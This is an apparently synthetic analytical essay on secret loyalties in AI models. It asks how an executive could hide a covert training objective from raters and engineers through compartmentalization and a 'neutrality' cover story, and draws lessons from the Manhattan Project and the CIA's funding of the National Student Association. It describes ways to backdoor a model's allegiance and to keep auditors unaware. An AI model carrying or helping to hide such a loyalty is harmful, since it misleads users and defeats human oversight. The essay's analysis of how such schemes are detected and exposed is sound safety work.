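# Keeping contributors unaware of a covert AI training objective

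## Who knows what in a secret project

A secret loyalty is an undisclosed tendency, trained into an AI model, to advance a particular actor's interests. A company executive who wanted such a model would normally need help from other people, some of whom might refuse or report the plan if they understood it. To prevent this, the executive could divide the work and give each piece an ordinary explanation. Governments and companies have run secret projects this way before, and the method leaves contributors knowing very different things about the project.

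Suppose a contracting firm hires a woman to score a chatbot's answers for an AI company, on a project called "neutrality." Her screen shows several answers to a question about a public figure, such as whether a technology executive misled investors. Her instructions tell her to mark down answers that sound hostile or one-sided. She can't see whether the company trains the model on her scores, only uses them to measure a finished model, or keeps the scores for questions about one person and discards the rest.

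Real contractors do the job of this imaginary rater. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a code-named project in which hundreds of contractors improve OpenAI's ChatGPT. They pick a task from a dashboard, read a real user's conversation, summarize what the user wanted, and then use instruction guides to rate and critique a set of possible replies. The guides have ordinary aims, such as less flattery. A second article, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), reports, based on an internal document, that some projects have more than ten thousand contractors. Some of them only review the others' work.

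Neutrality projects are ordinary too. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic has publicly described how it trains Claude for "political even-handedness." In July 2025 President Trump signed an order that bars federal agencies from buying models that fail a test of "ideological neutrality." The same month, according to The New Republic, Missouri's attorney general sent demand letters to four technology companies because their chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism. A company with government customers therefore has a commercial reason to pay people to score answers about politicians, and a rater would have no reason to be suspicious based on the project's name alone.

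### What counts as a secret loyalty

Researchers were already using the term "secret loyalty" in 2025. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Davidson and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as having a secret loyalty when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, and nobody discloses this to users, auditors or operators (the organizations that deploy the model). The principal may be a hostile state, an executive at the AI company or some other powerful party. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary of the paper by the research organization Forethought, also requires that someone caused the tendency on purpose.

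Under this definition, a secret loyalty must be both undisclosed and intended. If a developer's published rules say that the model should favor the developer, the loyalty is overt, and customers, journalists and regulators can contest it. An accidental bias doesn't count either. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to look up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that nobody had intended this. If that is right, the behavior was not a secret loyalty, although it looked like one from the outside.

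A bias trained into a chatbot is also harder to spot than one written into its prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with a user's question. Earlier that year, Grok briefly blocked results that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that an xAI cofounder blamed an employee who had pushed through an unapproved change to the prompt. A colleague with access can read and delete a line in a prompt, but a trained tendency is stored in the model's numerical weights, where nobody can read it in the same way.

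An informed contributor knows the true purpose of the project; intelligence agencies call such a person "witting." An unwitting contributor does not know the purpose their work serves. A team of informed contributors could build a secretly loyal model, but so could one informed person working with many unwitting contributors.

### Who does the work of post-training

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of writing. Post-training then uses examples, ratings and rewards to shape how it behaves. The developer's staff write the model specification, which states how the model should behave. Employees, contractors and, increasingly, other AI models write example answers and produce preference data, which records which of several answers a rater judged better. Engineers choose the data for a training run, then start and supervise it. Evaluation teams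 test the resulting model.

Raters often come from outside the company. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose values and data, reports that Anthropic's early raters came from the online labor marketplaces Mechanical Turk and Upwork. For Claude 3, Anthropic wrote that several outside platforms engage and manage the workers, who select preferred outputs, evaluate answers and try to provoke unsafe ones. Developers can use the resulting scores in different ways. *Feeding the machine* explains that in the method that gave ChatGPT its fluency, a second model learns from the ratings to predict what people would like, then rewards the chatbot for answers that fit the prediction. Google's raters do much the same work, but the company told Engadget, for *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, that their scores do not directly affect its algorithms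 and in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work.

This division of labor matters for secrecy because the pattern that reveals the objective may be visible only in the pooled data. A Princeton University project illustrates how small such a pattern could be. Just before the 2026 midterm elections, 160 Americans put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts with the memory feature on and off, and two AI judges scored each answer from −3 (favors the Democratic side) to +3 (favors the Republican side). *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) estimates that personalization added roughly a tenth of a point of slant. Of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, 2 contained outright voting recommendations; the rest of the slant seemed to lie in emphasis. Someone reading one answer at a time would not notice so small a difference,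 but someone with all the scores would notice it if they thought to sort them by the right variable.

### Four states of knowledge

In 1988 the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele classified secrets by whether an outsider knows that there is one. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed-door meeting about her performance, but not what happened in it, the secret is shallow. If she doesn't know that the meeting took place, the secret is deep. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) applied the distinction to governments. Inside a project the range is wider, since a contributor may also know the whole purpose or hold a false belief about it. Four people on the imaginary neutrality project illustrate these possibilities.

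If a manager tells an engineer that the model must protect the chief executive's reputation and that outsiders must not find out, the engineer can expose the project. He can tell a board member or a regulator who gave the order, what it was for and which files to open, and that single report can be enough to end the scheme.

His colleague on the infrastructure team knows only that there is a secret. She sees that a training run uses a dataset that two executives have permission to open and she does not. She doesn't know what the data are for, but she can report that the dataset exists, who controls it and when the run used it. An auditor can use that information to demand access. Pozen, following Scheppele, argues that the important property of shallow secrets is that the person kept out can decide whether to investigate.

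A rater who believes the cover story will tell an auditor in good faith that the project makes the model fairer. She is more useful to the scheme than an accomplice who has to lie, because the auditor has no lie to catch. But she also remembers the names in her queue and the wording of her guide, which are facts about the project even if she misunderstands them.

The fourth person, another contractor, takes whatever tasks the dashboard offers. He has no idea what they are for and has never asked. Nobody has lied to him. He might give his task history to an investigator who asked for it, but he would not come forward, because he doesn't think he has anything worth reporting. Unredacted's *What is deep secrecy* (2010) describes the same difficulty for people who file freedom-of-information requests, who struggle to ask for records they don't know exist.

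The secret is deep for both the rater and the contractor, since neither knows it exists, but they would discover it differently. If the cover story fails, the rater learns both that the project has another purpose and that someone deceived her, which gives her a strong motive to talk. The contractor has no false belief to correct, but he may start to wonder and ask. If he is refused an answer, he learns that there is a secret, and if he is given a false one, he may come to believe a cover story as the rater did. Many real raters seem to be at some stage of this process. One who worked on Google's products told the Guardian, in a remark that Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* repeats, that the raters had "no idea where it was going" and did not know who would use their work or why. That rater had noticed that information was missing, which is not in itself evidence that anyone was hiding it.

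Timing also matters. Pozen measures the depth of a secret by how many people know it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. An engineer who works out a model's hidden purpose before release can stop the release, but a year after release the model may already be running in thousands of organizations.

### Withholding and lying

Compartmentalization means dividing a project so that each group sees only its own part. It usually relies on need-to-know, the rule that people receive only the information their task requires. In the US government's version, reproduced in NIST's *need-to-know* glossary entry, an official must determine that a person requires specific classified information for a lawful and authorized function. The Manhattan Project applied the rule to a very large workforce.

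A cover story is a false but believable account of what a project is for. It fills the gap that compartmentalization leaves in people's knowledge, and the two methods fail in different ways.

Contributors can notice that information is being withheld and ask about it, but they learn very little from being told that they may not see the rest of the project, because withholding is common in AI work and mostly innocent. The judges in the Princeton audit did not know which answers ChatGPT had personalized, because that knowledge could have biased their scores. One of the OpenAI documents that Cox obtained instructs reviewers not to tell raters why they are suspected of using AI, since raters who know the signs can hide them. Companies also withhold information to protect trade secrets and users' privacy.

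A cover story stops contributors' questions, but it also makes a claim that others can check. Suppose the claim is that the model is being trained for "neutrality." *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard of "maximum equal approval" for controversial topics. As many people as possible from each side should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve. Anyone with access to the model can test this by showing its answers to people on both sides and counting how many approve. If answers about one executive satisfy only his admirers, while answers about comparable executives win more approval from their critics, the model is not neutral in this sense. An auditor can establish this without testimony from anyone who knew the real objective.

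Such a check works only if the auditor thinks of testing that executive, and even then the auditor can't tell from a failed test whether the cause is a hidden purpose or poor work. The company may also have promised only "balance" or "fairness" rather than equal approval, and those words are vague enough to fit almost any result. A vague cover story is harder to refute, but it also gives raters less guidance on what to mark up or down.

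### The number of possible witnesses

For anyone who has to prevent such a scheme, then, the question is whether unwitting work reduces the number of people who could expose it, and at what cost to the scheme. (Whether an executive would need staff at all is itself in dispute. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) judged that inserting a secret loyalty unnoticed would be very difficult at that time, partly because of the technical work involved, but expected AI systems to take that work over.)

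Some simple arithmetic shows why the answer is not obvious. Let *n* informed contributors each have a probability *p* of exposing the scheme, and let *m* unwitting contributors each have a smaller probability *q* of working out enough to do so. If they act independently, the chance that the secret holds is

(1 − *p*)^*n* × (1 − *q*)^*m*

As an illustration, imagine a project with five informed people, who each have a 5 percent chance of exposing the secret, and a thousand unwitting raters, who each have a 0.1 percent chance. The probability that nobody exposes it is about 77 percent for the informed group, 37 percent for the raters, and 28 percent for both together. If all 1,005 people knew the purpose and each had a 5 percent chance of exposing it, that probability would be practically zero. Keeping the raters unaware therefore makes the secret much more likely to be kept, but in this example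 the raters as a group are still more likely to expose it than the informed people are.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, and the error could go either way. Raters compare notes in chat channels, so one person's suspicion can spread, but they have all read the same guide, and a story that convinces one will probably convince most. *q* also depends on whether people pass on what they notice. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by a technology workers' union and an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Of those surveyed, 74 percent were concerned about AI's contribution to disinformation, so indifference is not the main obstacle. The study also criticizes restrictive non-disclosure agreements, which can keep a worker quiet about a suspicion she would otherwise share.

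Written guidance is the material most likely to leak, because every rater needs it. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* used internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees to show that xAI had told its raters to look out for "woke ideology." xAI had been open with its raters about that political aim. A company with a hidden aim would have to write guidance that fits the cover story and still produces the data it wants, and these requirements conflict. For example, a rater who sincerely believes in neutrality will mark down an answer that flatters the chief executive. Her manager cannot correct her without either telling her the purpose or inventing another reason, which must also fit the facts.

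## The Manhattan Project's uninformed workforce, 1942–1945

The Manhattan Project was the American-led program, with British and Canadian partners, that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US Army took charge of it in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon, in command. Groves needed very large numbers of builders, machine operators, chemists, clerks and suppliers, and he wanted almost none of them to know they were helping to make a bomb. Much of the project's paperwork is now public, so historians can check how well this workforce kept the secret and what problems its ignorance caused.

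### How Groves divided the work

Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security." The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, describes the compartmentalization regulations, which restricted information to those who needed to know it, required employees to work in small teams where possible, and barred them from inspecting or discussing other teams' work.

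Civilian officials had applied such rules to research laboratories before the Army arrived. Groves's staff extended them to almost everything, including purchasing. Engineers divided the production plants' blueprints so that nobody who held one part could tell much about the whole. Manufacturers were not allowed to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place. When the plants were ready to start, managers split the orders for raw materials among several suppliers, because a single large order might have shown what the materials were for.

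The color of workers' badges showed how much they were allowed to know. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), construction workers, junior engineers and metalworkers generally wore red or blue badges and learned only what their tasks required. Senior physicists and engineers wore white badges and generally knew that the goal was a bomb. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, people with white badges could also attend lectures on the project's progress by the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer. He insisted on weekly scientific meetings because he thought the laboratory could not solve its hardest problems without them.

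The distance between sites also helped keep workers uninformed. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium and Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and nobody could travel from one site to another without Groves's permission. Even senior scientists needed a written agreement to exchange results, and the physicist Henry Smyth, who ran two divisions, joked that the rules forbade him to talk to himself (Wellerstein, 2013, *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*). A June 1943 agreement between Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who headed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, named the people who could talk to each other and barred them from sharing certain information about weapons, production reactors and schedules.

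Groves also applied the rule to Congress. At first the money came from a general budget for Army engineering. In 1944, when the project needed at least $600 million for the coming fiscal year, the War Department briefed seven congressional leaders, who got the money approved without telling most of their colleagues what it was for. Representative Albert Engel of Michigan, a member of the House Appropriations Committee, noticed the spending without help from any worker who knew about the bomb. He had heard rumors of waste, and in February 1945 he refused to approve the next request without examining it. The Secretary of War and another congressman persuaded him to hold back his objections in return for a visit to some of the project's sites.

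### What the operators at Oak Ridge knew

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form needed for a bomb. One of the Oak Ridge plants separated it with powerful magnets, which bent streams of electrically charged uranium atoms so that the lighter ones followed a slightly different path. The operators, many of them young women just out of high school, sat at tall control panels and turned dials when the meter readings changed. Wellerstein writes in *The Manhattan Project* that they did not know they were aiming uranium, much less that they were making fuel for a new weapon.

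In a statement on August 6, 1945, reproduced in a TCC library guide, President Truman said that few of the Manhattan Project's workers knew what they had been producing. He said they saw great quantities of material go into the plants and nothing come out, because the finished explosive was so small.

Most people at Oak Ridge had no explanation of their work. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, officials made up a plausible but false account of the process and the product for those at the electromagnetic plant, and warned them that they were hearing it only so that they could do their jobs. Such a warning can make a worker think her employer has trusted her with a secret. She then has less reason to look for another one behind it, and she can't easily repeat the story to someone who might tell her it is wrong.

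Ignorance does not seem to have made the operators worse at their work. Kenneth Nichols, the Army officer who ran the project's engineering district under Groves, later described a production contest that the operators won against the physicists who had developed the machines. The operators followed their instructions and reset the dials, while the physicists kept stopping to investigate small fluctuations. Nichols had a stake in the system, so his story deserves some caution, but the explanation is plausible. An operator could see from her meter at once when a setting was wrong and correct it without knowing what the machine made, whereas a rater who scores chatbot answers for a hidden purpose has no such immediate check.

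All of these operators knew they were working on something secret. They had signed a pledge of silence, and they passed guards, fences and billboards about loose talk on their way to work. In Scheppele's terms, the secret was shallow for them, although some of them believed a false account of the process. Groves could therefore tell people openly not to ask, and refusing to answer them aroused no new suspicion. An executive training a secret loyalty into an AI could get some of the same effect from a company's ordinary confidentiality rules. But if he told raters that the "neutrality" project had a hidden purpose, some of them would start looking for it.

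### How many people knew

Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, took his figures from a once-secret personnel report. Employment peaked at 125,310 in the middle of 1944. Workers constantly quit or lost their jobs, and by assuming that the project replaced about 17 percent of its workforce each month, he estimates that it had hired about 485,000 people by August 1945. He was counting hires, so anyone who left and came back may be counted twice.

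The total number of people who ever worked on the project matters more for secrecy than the number employed at any one time, because former employees can talk as easily as current ones. In an average month, about a fifth of Hanford's construction workers left, some because of illness and others for better jobs or because of bad working conditions. Groves could tolerate this turnover partly because the people who left knew so little about the project.

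The number who knew the purpose is less certain. In August 1945 *Life* magazine guessed that a few dozen men had known the full meaning of the project and that perhaps a thousand others had known it involved atoms. A few dozen must be too low a count of everyone who knew the goal was a bomb, since some seventy scientists in Chicago alone signed a petition about how the government should use it. Los Alamos had more than 2,500 staff by the end of the war. Wellerstein writes that most residents there did not know the final goal, but the scientists with white badges did. A total between several hundred and two thousand fits these facts better, and even two thousand would be less than half a percent of everyone hired.

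### What ignorance cost

The most specific evidence that ignorance slowed the work comes from *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave some thirty years later. He remembers a group of young soldiers who used IBM punched-card machines to calculate how much energy a bomb would release. The Army had picked them from all over the country for their engineering ability, put them in barracks and told them nothing. They processed numbers they did not understand and finished three problems in nine months. Then Feynman took over the group, and Oppenheimer got permission from the security officers for him to explain what the numbers meant. The soldiers began to work at night without supervision, invented better procedures and finished nine problems in three months.

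That is a ninefold increase in the monthly rate, but telling the group its purpose cannot account for all of it. By Feynman's account, his predecessor, Stanley Frankel, had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that he had stopped supervising anyone. The group therefore got an attentive manager at about the same time as it learned its purpose. It also began to run two or three problems through the machines at once, on cards of different colors, which raised the number finished each month without speeding up any single problem. Feynman's figures are also not quite consistent. Nine problems in three months is three a month, but later in the talk he quotes a colleague as saying that the group was producing nearly two, which would make the increase less than sixfold.

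The new manager does not explain all of the gain, and some of it probably came from telling the soldiers what their work was for. Shortly before the first bomb test, the group had to finish an urgent calculation in about a month. While Feynman was away for three days, the soldiers noticed that an error on one card affected only the neighboring cards in the next cycle, then a few more in the cycle after that. Instead of starting again, they ran a small deck of cards from around the error through the machines, caught up with the main deck and corrected it. People who do not know what a calculation is for are less likely to look for such a shortcut, and the parallel running may have come from the same new interest in the work. However, nobody can tell from one man's recollection of one group how much of the gain came from telling them.

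Feynman also told a story about safety at Oak Ridge. Los Alamos had sent the staff there instructions for measuring how much uranium-235 a sample contained, but they kept getting it wrong. The physicist Emilio Segrè asked to see what they were doing. The Army at first refused because it wanted to keep Los Alamos's knowledge in one place. When Segrè finally went, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium nitrate solution and asked whether they planned to handle the purified material the same way. They said yes, and were astonished when he asked whether it would explode.

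Enriched uranium can sustain a chain reaction once enough of it is close together. Army officers knew roughly how much a bomb required and had concluded that the plant would never hold that much purified material. They did not know that water slows neutrons, and that slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily. Feynman put the amount needed in solution at roughly a hundredth of what a bomb required. A chain reaction in the solution could have released a burst of radiation and killed the people nearby, though it would not have exploded like a bomb. The solution Segrè saw was evidently still harmless, but the same methods would have become dangerous once enriched uranium arrived in quantity.

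Oppenheimer had two groups calculate how much fissile material could safely be stored together, and he sent Feynman to Oak Ridge with the results. Feynman found boxes stacked on both sides of the same wall, which Segrè had missed. A colonel wanted him to give the staff the safety rules without the physics. Feynman answered that the staff could not follow the rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant unless the physics was explained. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The engineers then set up their own groups to do the calculations and redesigned the plant.

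Closer supervision inside the plant could not have prevented this danger, because the chemists had never heard of the hazard and the physicists who understood it could not see the containers. Somebody had to cross the boundary between the two groups, and by asking his question, Segrè revealed something to the staff that the Army had meant to keep from them. The manager of a sincere rater on the imaginary neutrality project would face much the same difficulty.

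Scientists complained of larger losses. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, told a congressional committee after the war that compartmentalization had delayed an essential discovery about uranium-235 by eighteen months, because the people who each knew half of the answer could not combine what they knew. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse, left Los Alamos after a month, citing the security policy as one reason. But Groves thought ignorance made people more efficient because they concentrated on their own jobs.

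The argument cannot be settled, because no one can rerun the project under looser rules. Groves's claim fits the dial operators well enough but not the researchers, who do not know in advance which facts they will need. The weekly meetings at Los Alamos were in effect a concession to this problem. James Franck, a German-born physicist who worked in Chicago, said in September 1945 that the Army had been right to insist on secrecy but that the policy had wasted talent and time.

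### Leaks that did not reveal the bomb

Information leaked from the project constantly. Counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,500 cases in which someone had passed classified information to an unauthorized person, as well as about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes these figures from the security volume of the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*, a 36-volume internal account that Groves commissioned in late 1944. The National Counterintelligence Center writes of about a hundred "instances" of espionage, but the official historians were counting suspicions, not all of which proved correct.

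Most of the 1,500 leaks seem to have been accidental. Gizmodo's *Secrets of the Manhattan Project Leaked 1500 Times During World War II* retells several of them. An Oak Ridge secretary whose job had made her an informed contributor, or nearly one, wrote to her uncle that the war would end quickly once someone used "the product." She dropped the letter on a bus and lost her job. An engineer carrying secret papers to Oak Ridge left them in a New York railroad station while he telephoned his wife.

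Other cases involved no leak from inside. At a dinner party in March 1945, a naval lieutenant wondered aloud when the country would use the atomic bomb and said that several thousand people were working on it in Tennessee. When agents questioned him, he recalled a 1942 lecture at Harvard and articles in technical magazines. He knew of a large secret project in Tennessee and had assumed that it was about atomic power. Compartmentalization can't prevent this kind of inference because it doesn't depend on access to the project.

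The 1,500 cases amount to about one for every 320 of the 485,000 people hired, although some of the people who talked never worked on the project. The witness formula given earlier treats a secret as lost once a single person exposes it. By that standard, if each of the 485,000 had only a 1-in-100,000 chance of exposing the project's purpose, Groves would have had less than a 1 percent chance of keeping it secret. The secret survived because most people who talked knew too little to reveal it, and because officials could often contain what they did say.

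The press leak that Wellerstein considers the worst shows both effects. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* printed a story by John Raper, a columnist who had vacationed in New Mexico. He named Los Alamos and Oppenheimer, described the fences and armed guards, and reported that no mechanic there was allowed to finish a piece of work. But the local people he had spoken to could offer only guesses, including chemical weapons and a beam that stopped aircraft engines, and none of them guessed an atomic bomb. The Office of Censorship then kept *Time* from following up, and Groves considered having Raper drafted until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. Wellerstein points out that the project was also lucky, since a spy who understood physics might have inferred more from Oppenheimer's name than the readers in Cleveland did.

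Suppressing information could also attract attention. American scientists had begun to withhold papers on nuclear fission in 1940, and the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the subject had disappeared from American journals and wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942. Officials at the Office of Censorship advised Groves to let newspapers near Oak Ridge and Hanford print some local news about the sites, because complete silence would have looked stranger.

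### The spies

The serious leaks went to the Soviet Union, then an ally, and the worst came from scientists who understood the weapon. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet agents a substantial part of the technical knowledge of the bomb. British authorities did not arrest him until 1950. Theodore Hall, who joined the laboratory as a physicist at 18, also passed information about the bomb, and the public did not learn of it until the 1990s.

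The project's investigators missed both men during the war. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes the official historians as believing that prompt action had prevented any substantial loss of information to spies. The estimate of 100 suspected cases therefore reflects what the investigators noticed and is a poor guide to the damage.

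David Greenglass, an Army sergeant who worked as a machinist at Los Alamos, later testified that he learned the purpose of the project from his wife. She had heard it from Julius Rosenberg, who was already working for Soviet intelligence. Groves's rules controlled what Greenglass's superiors told him, but they could not stop an outsider who knew about the bomb from telling him. Contributors to a covert AI project could similarly learn its purpose from a journalist or an auditor who had worked it out.

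Soviet agents looked for people who had something worth passing on, and dial operators had very little, so none of this proves that physicists were less loyal. Compartmentalization limited what most workers could reveal, but it did not make the informed people more discreet, and Groves could not choose them for discretion alone. In June 1943 an Army investigator reported that Oppenheimer might still have a connection with the Communist Party, and listed replacing him as one option. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance anyway because he considered him essential. An executive with a secret training objective would likewise have to inform whoever had the skills to carry it out, whether or not he trusted them.

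He would also have more to fear from each of them. Fuchs needed several meetings to give the Soviet Union the technical details it wanted, but an engineer who knew about a secret loyalty could reveal the damaging fact, that someone intended it, in one sentence.

### Who objected

The moral objections to the bomb came from people who knew about it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, had joined because he feared that Germany would build one first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up, and he left Los Alamos. As he told it forty years later, the authorities let him go on condition that he not discuss his reasons, and his colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland. The project used this cover story to hide his objection from colleagues who already knew the purpose of the work and might have shared his doubts.

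Rotblat's case also shows that an informed contributor's knowledge can go out of date. By late 1944, according to Wellerstein, officials had more or less concluded that Germany posed no atomic threat, and the project's aim was shifting to using the bomb against Japan. Many scientists had agreed to work on a defense against Hitler, and few had any say in the new plan. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer discouraged discussion of how the government should use the weapon.

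In Chicago the scientists had more time to argue. In June 1945 a committee led by Franck wrote a report against using the first bomb on a city. A government committee considered the report, but a panel of scientific advisers that included Oppenheimer rejected the idea of a harmless demonstration. The following month Szilard circulated a petition, which some seventy of his colleagues signed. It asked the president not to use atomic bombs against Japan unless he had made the surrender terms public and Japan had refused them. The petition was delayed in Army channels, and Truman apparently did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

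The operators at Oak Ridge could not have signed such a petition because they did not know about the bomb. Many of them might have approved of it, but Groves did not have to find out. Not having to find out would be the main advantage of an uninformed workforce for someone whose purpose most workers would reject.

Yet the scientists who objected did not expose the project. Rotblat kept his promise of silence, and Franck and Szilard took their objections to the government, not to newspapers. If an objection threatens secrecy only when it leads to disclosure, these informed scientists were less of a risk than the secretary who wrote to her uncle.

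### What depended on the war

Much of this restraint came from the war. The official historians, whom Aftergood quotes, wrote that people protected information largely out of patriotism and loyalty to the men who were fighting. Security officers could tell workers very little about the project, so they asked them to accept the need for secrecy on faith. Such an appeal works for a government at war with Germany and Japan, but it would be much weaker from a chief executive who could cite only the company's commercial interests.

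Most workers would probably have accepted the real purpose, and some recruiters relied on that. Robert Wilson, a physicist at Princeton, was not supposed to tell anyone about the bomb, but he told Richard Feynman because he was sure Feynman would then feel obliged to join. Feynman refused and went back to his thesis. After a few minutes he began to think about what would happen if Hitler got the bomb first, and he went to Wilson's meeting that afternoon. The chemist Glenn Seaborg instead told recruits that the work was more important than the discovery of electricity and that he would explain it when they came, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

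This limits how far the story of the computing group applies to a covert AI project. The soldiers worked harder after Feynman's lecture because they were excited to learn that they were helping to fight the war. Raters who learned that they had been training a chatbot to protect an executive would understand their task better, but they would be unlikely to volunteer for night shifts. A project that keeps its contributors ignorant loses the improvement they would have made if they had known its purpose. When they would reject that purpose, the loss is probably smaller than the improvement Feynman reported, and telling them would also create new witnesses.

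Groves also had powers that no company has. His censors read the mail at Los Alamos and checked some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for references to the project. His agents worked undercover as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers to watch suspects, and workers knew they could go to prison for talking. A company can write strict non-disclosure agreements and monitor its own computers, but it cannot stop a newspaper from printing what a former contractor says. But the company would need far fewer people than Groves did, and it would not have to hide a town.

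Finally, Groves needed to keep the secret for only about three years. Before the bombing of Japan, he had asked Smyth to write an official account for publication. The government released it on August 12, 1945, six days after Hiroshima, and anyone who had worked at Oak Ridge could then read what the plants had been for. A secret loyalty, by contrast, has to stay hidden for as long as the principal wants to use it, and during that time anyone who helped train the model may learn something that makes them reconsider what they were doing.

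## Front organizations and civilian cover in the Cold War, 1950–1992

Cold War governments adopted Groves's need-to-know rules, but many of their projects could not have worked at a closed site. A student union or a university laboratory is useful as a disguise only while the people around it suspect nothing. Every worker at Oak Ridge could see that there was a secret, but these later projects had to hide that a secret existed at all. Some used front organizations, which appear independent but pass on a hidden sponsor's money or orders. Others put secret work inside a civilian business or research network and gave it a civilian explanation. Enough evidence survives from three American projects and one Soviet project to show who knew, how long the secret held and how it came out.

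### The National Student Association

The US National Student Association was a federation of student governments at more than 300 colleges. Its delegates met every August to elect officers and debate resolutions, and it sent representatives abroad to deal with foreign student unions. Presidents Truman, Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson sent greetings to its meetings.

From 1952 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) secretly paid for most of the U.S. National Student Association's work abroad. It wanted a Western rival to the Communist-controlled International Union of Students. The agency also came to use the association as a cover, a recruiting ground and a source of information, according to Warner (1999), *Three Case Studies of the CIA's Covert Support of American Anti-Communist Groups*, a CIA history that the government kept secret until 2023. By Warner's figures, the CIA paid roughly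 $3.5 million through the 1966 budget year.

Most of the members' work was genuine. They argued about segregation, the draft and Vietnam and voted as they pleased. The CIA rarely interfered, because students in Asia and Africa would not have listened to Americans who only repeated their government's policy. Unwitting members did not have to pretend, and the more independent they were, the more convincing the front became. An executive training a secret loyalty into an AI would not have this advantage, because sincere raters would work against him.

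About five or six officers and staff members of the National Student Association knew about the CIA's involvement each year, according to *Ramparts*, the magazine that exposed the arrangement. *CIA Controls NSA*, a press report on the magazine's findings, says that someone would first ask a student whether he would work on international affairs for the association. If he agreed, he signed a national security oath and was then told that he was working for the CIA. The Harvard Crimson reported that he also learned that he could go to prison for 20 years if he talked. A student who would have refused to work for the CIA therefore learned of its role only after he had promised to keep it secret.

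Some of the informed students did not mind. After the exposure, twelve former presidents of the association signed a public letter saying that they had worked with the CIA knowingly and had kept their independence. Former association officers often joined the agency and then supervised their successors, so a new president heard about the arrangement from people he already trusted. Warner compares this group to an elite campus secret society with clandestine alumni.

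People who hadn't been told of the CIA's role believed the National Student Association was independent. In The Nation's *The CIA's Student-Activism Phase*, the activist Tom Hayden recalled that the association asked him to write a pamphlet on the civil rights movement for worldwide distribution, then rejected it without explanation. It also turned him down for a summer seminar on international relations. He learned only later that the CIA was behind the pamphlet request and that the seminar was used to vet future agents.

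Money was the weak point of the cover. The association's international vice president regularly had to explain how American students could afford to post representatives overseas, and why the generous foundations that paid for this would not pay for anything at home. Members of Students for a Democratic Society, a radical group, read the association's annual reports and publicly concluded that it must be taking covert government money. Warner writes that the conservative columnist William F. Buckley, Jr., also recognized one of the association's supposed sponsors as a government front, though Buckley seems to have objected mainly that the government was supporting the wrong students. The arrangement continued because nobody could yet prove that the government was paying.

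Philip Sherburne became president of the association in 1965 and wanted to free it from the CIA. His director of development, Michael Wood, was in charge of raising money but did not know about the CIA's involvement. Sherburne would not give him full authority over fundraising or explain why, and Wood threatened to resign. In March 1966 Sherburne took him to lunch at a Washington restaurant and told him about the CIA, partly to keep the peace in the office while Sherburne was away. The Harvard Crimson gave another reason, which was that Wood could not look for new sources of money unless he knew which of the old ones had to go. Either way, Sherburne could no longer manage Wood without telling him the truth, because Wood's job required him to understand the funding that the cover story misrepresented.

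Sherburne expected Wood to keep the secret. That September the association dismissed Wood to save money, and in the autumn he took a 50-page memo to *Ramparts*. The magazine said he had acted on principle. Warner thinks he was probably retaliating against the people who had fired him, but Warner was writing for the agency that Wood had embarrassed. Wood could easily have had both motives. The secret had already leaked before then, when a drunken member of the association, perhaps Wood or Sherburne himself, described the arrangement to another student leader, Ed Schwartz.

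*Ramparts* could check Wood's account against public records. In August 1964 Wright Patman, a Texas congressman who was investigating tax-exempt foundations, had announced in an open hearing that the CIA had passed money through a charity called the J.M. Kaplan Fund. He also named eight other funds that had contributed to it. The eight had also given money to genuine foundations, and because some of these had filed a tax form incorrectly, anyone could look up who had paid them. In 1964, for example, the Rabb Foundation received $6,000 from the Price Fund, one of the eight, and gave $6,000 to the Student Association to pay off a debt. Reporters could use matching sums like these to trace the money back to a group of paper foundations run from law offices.

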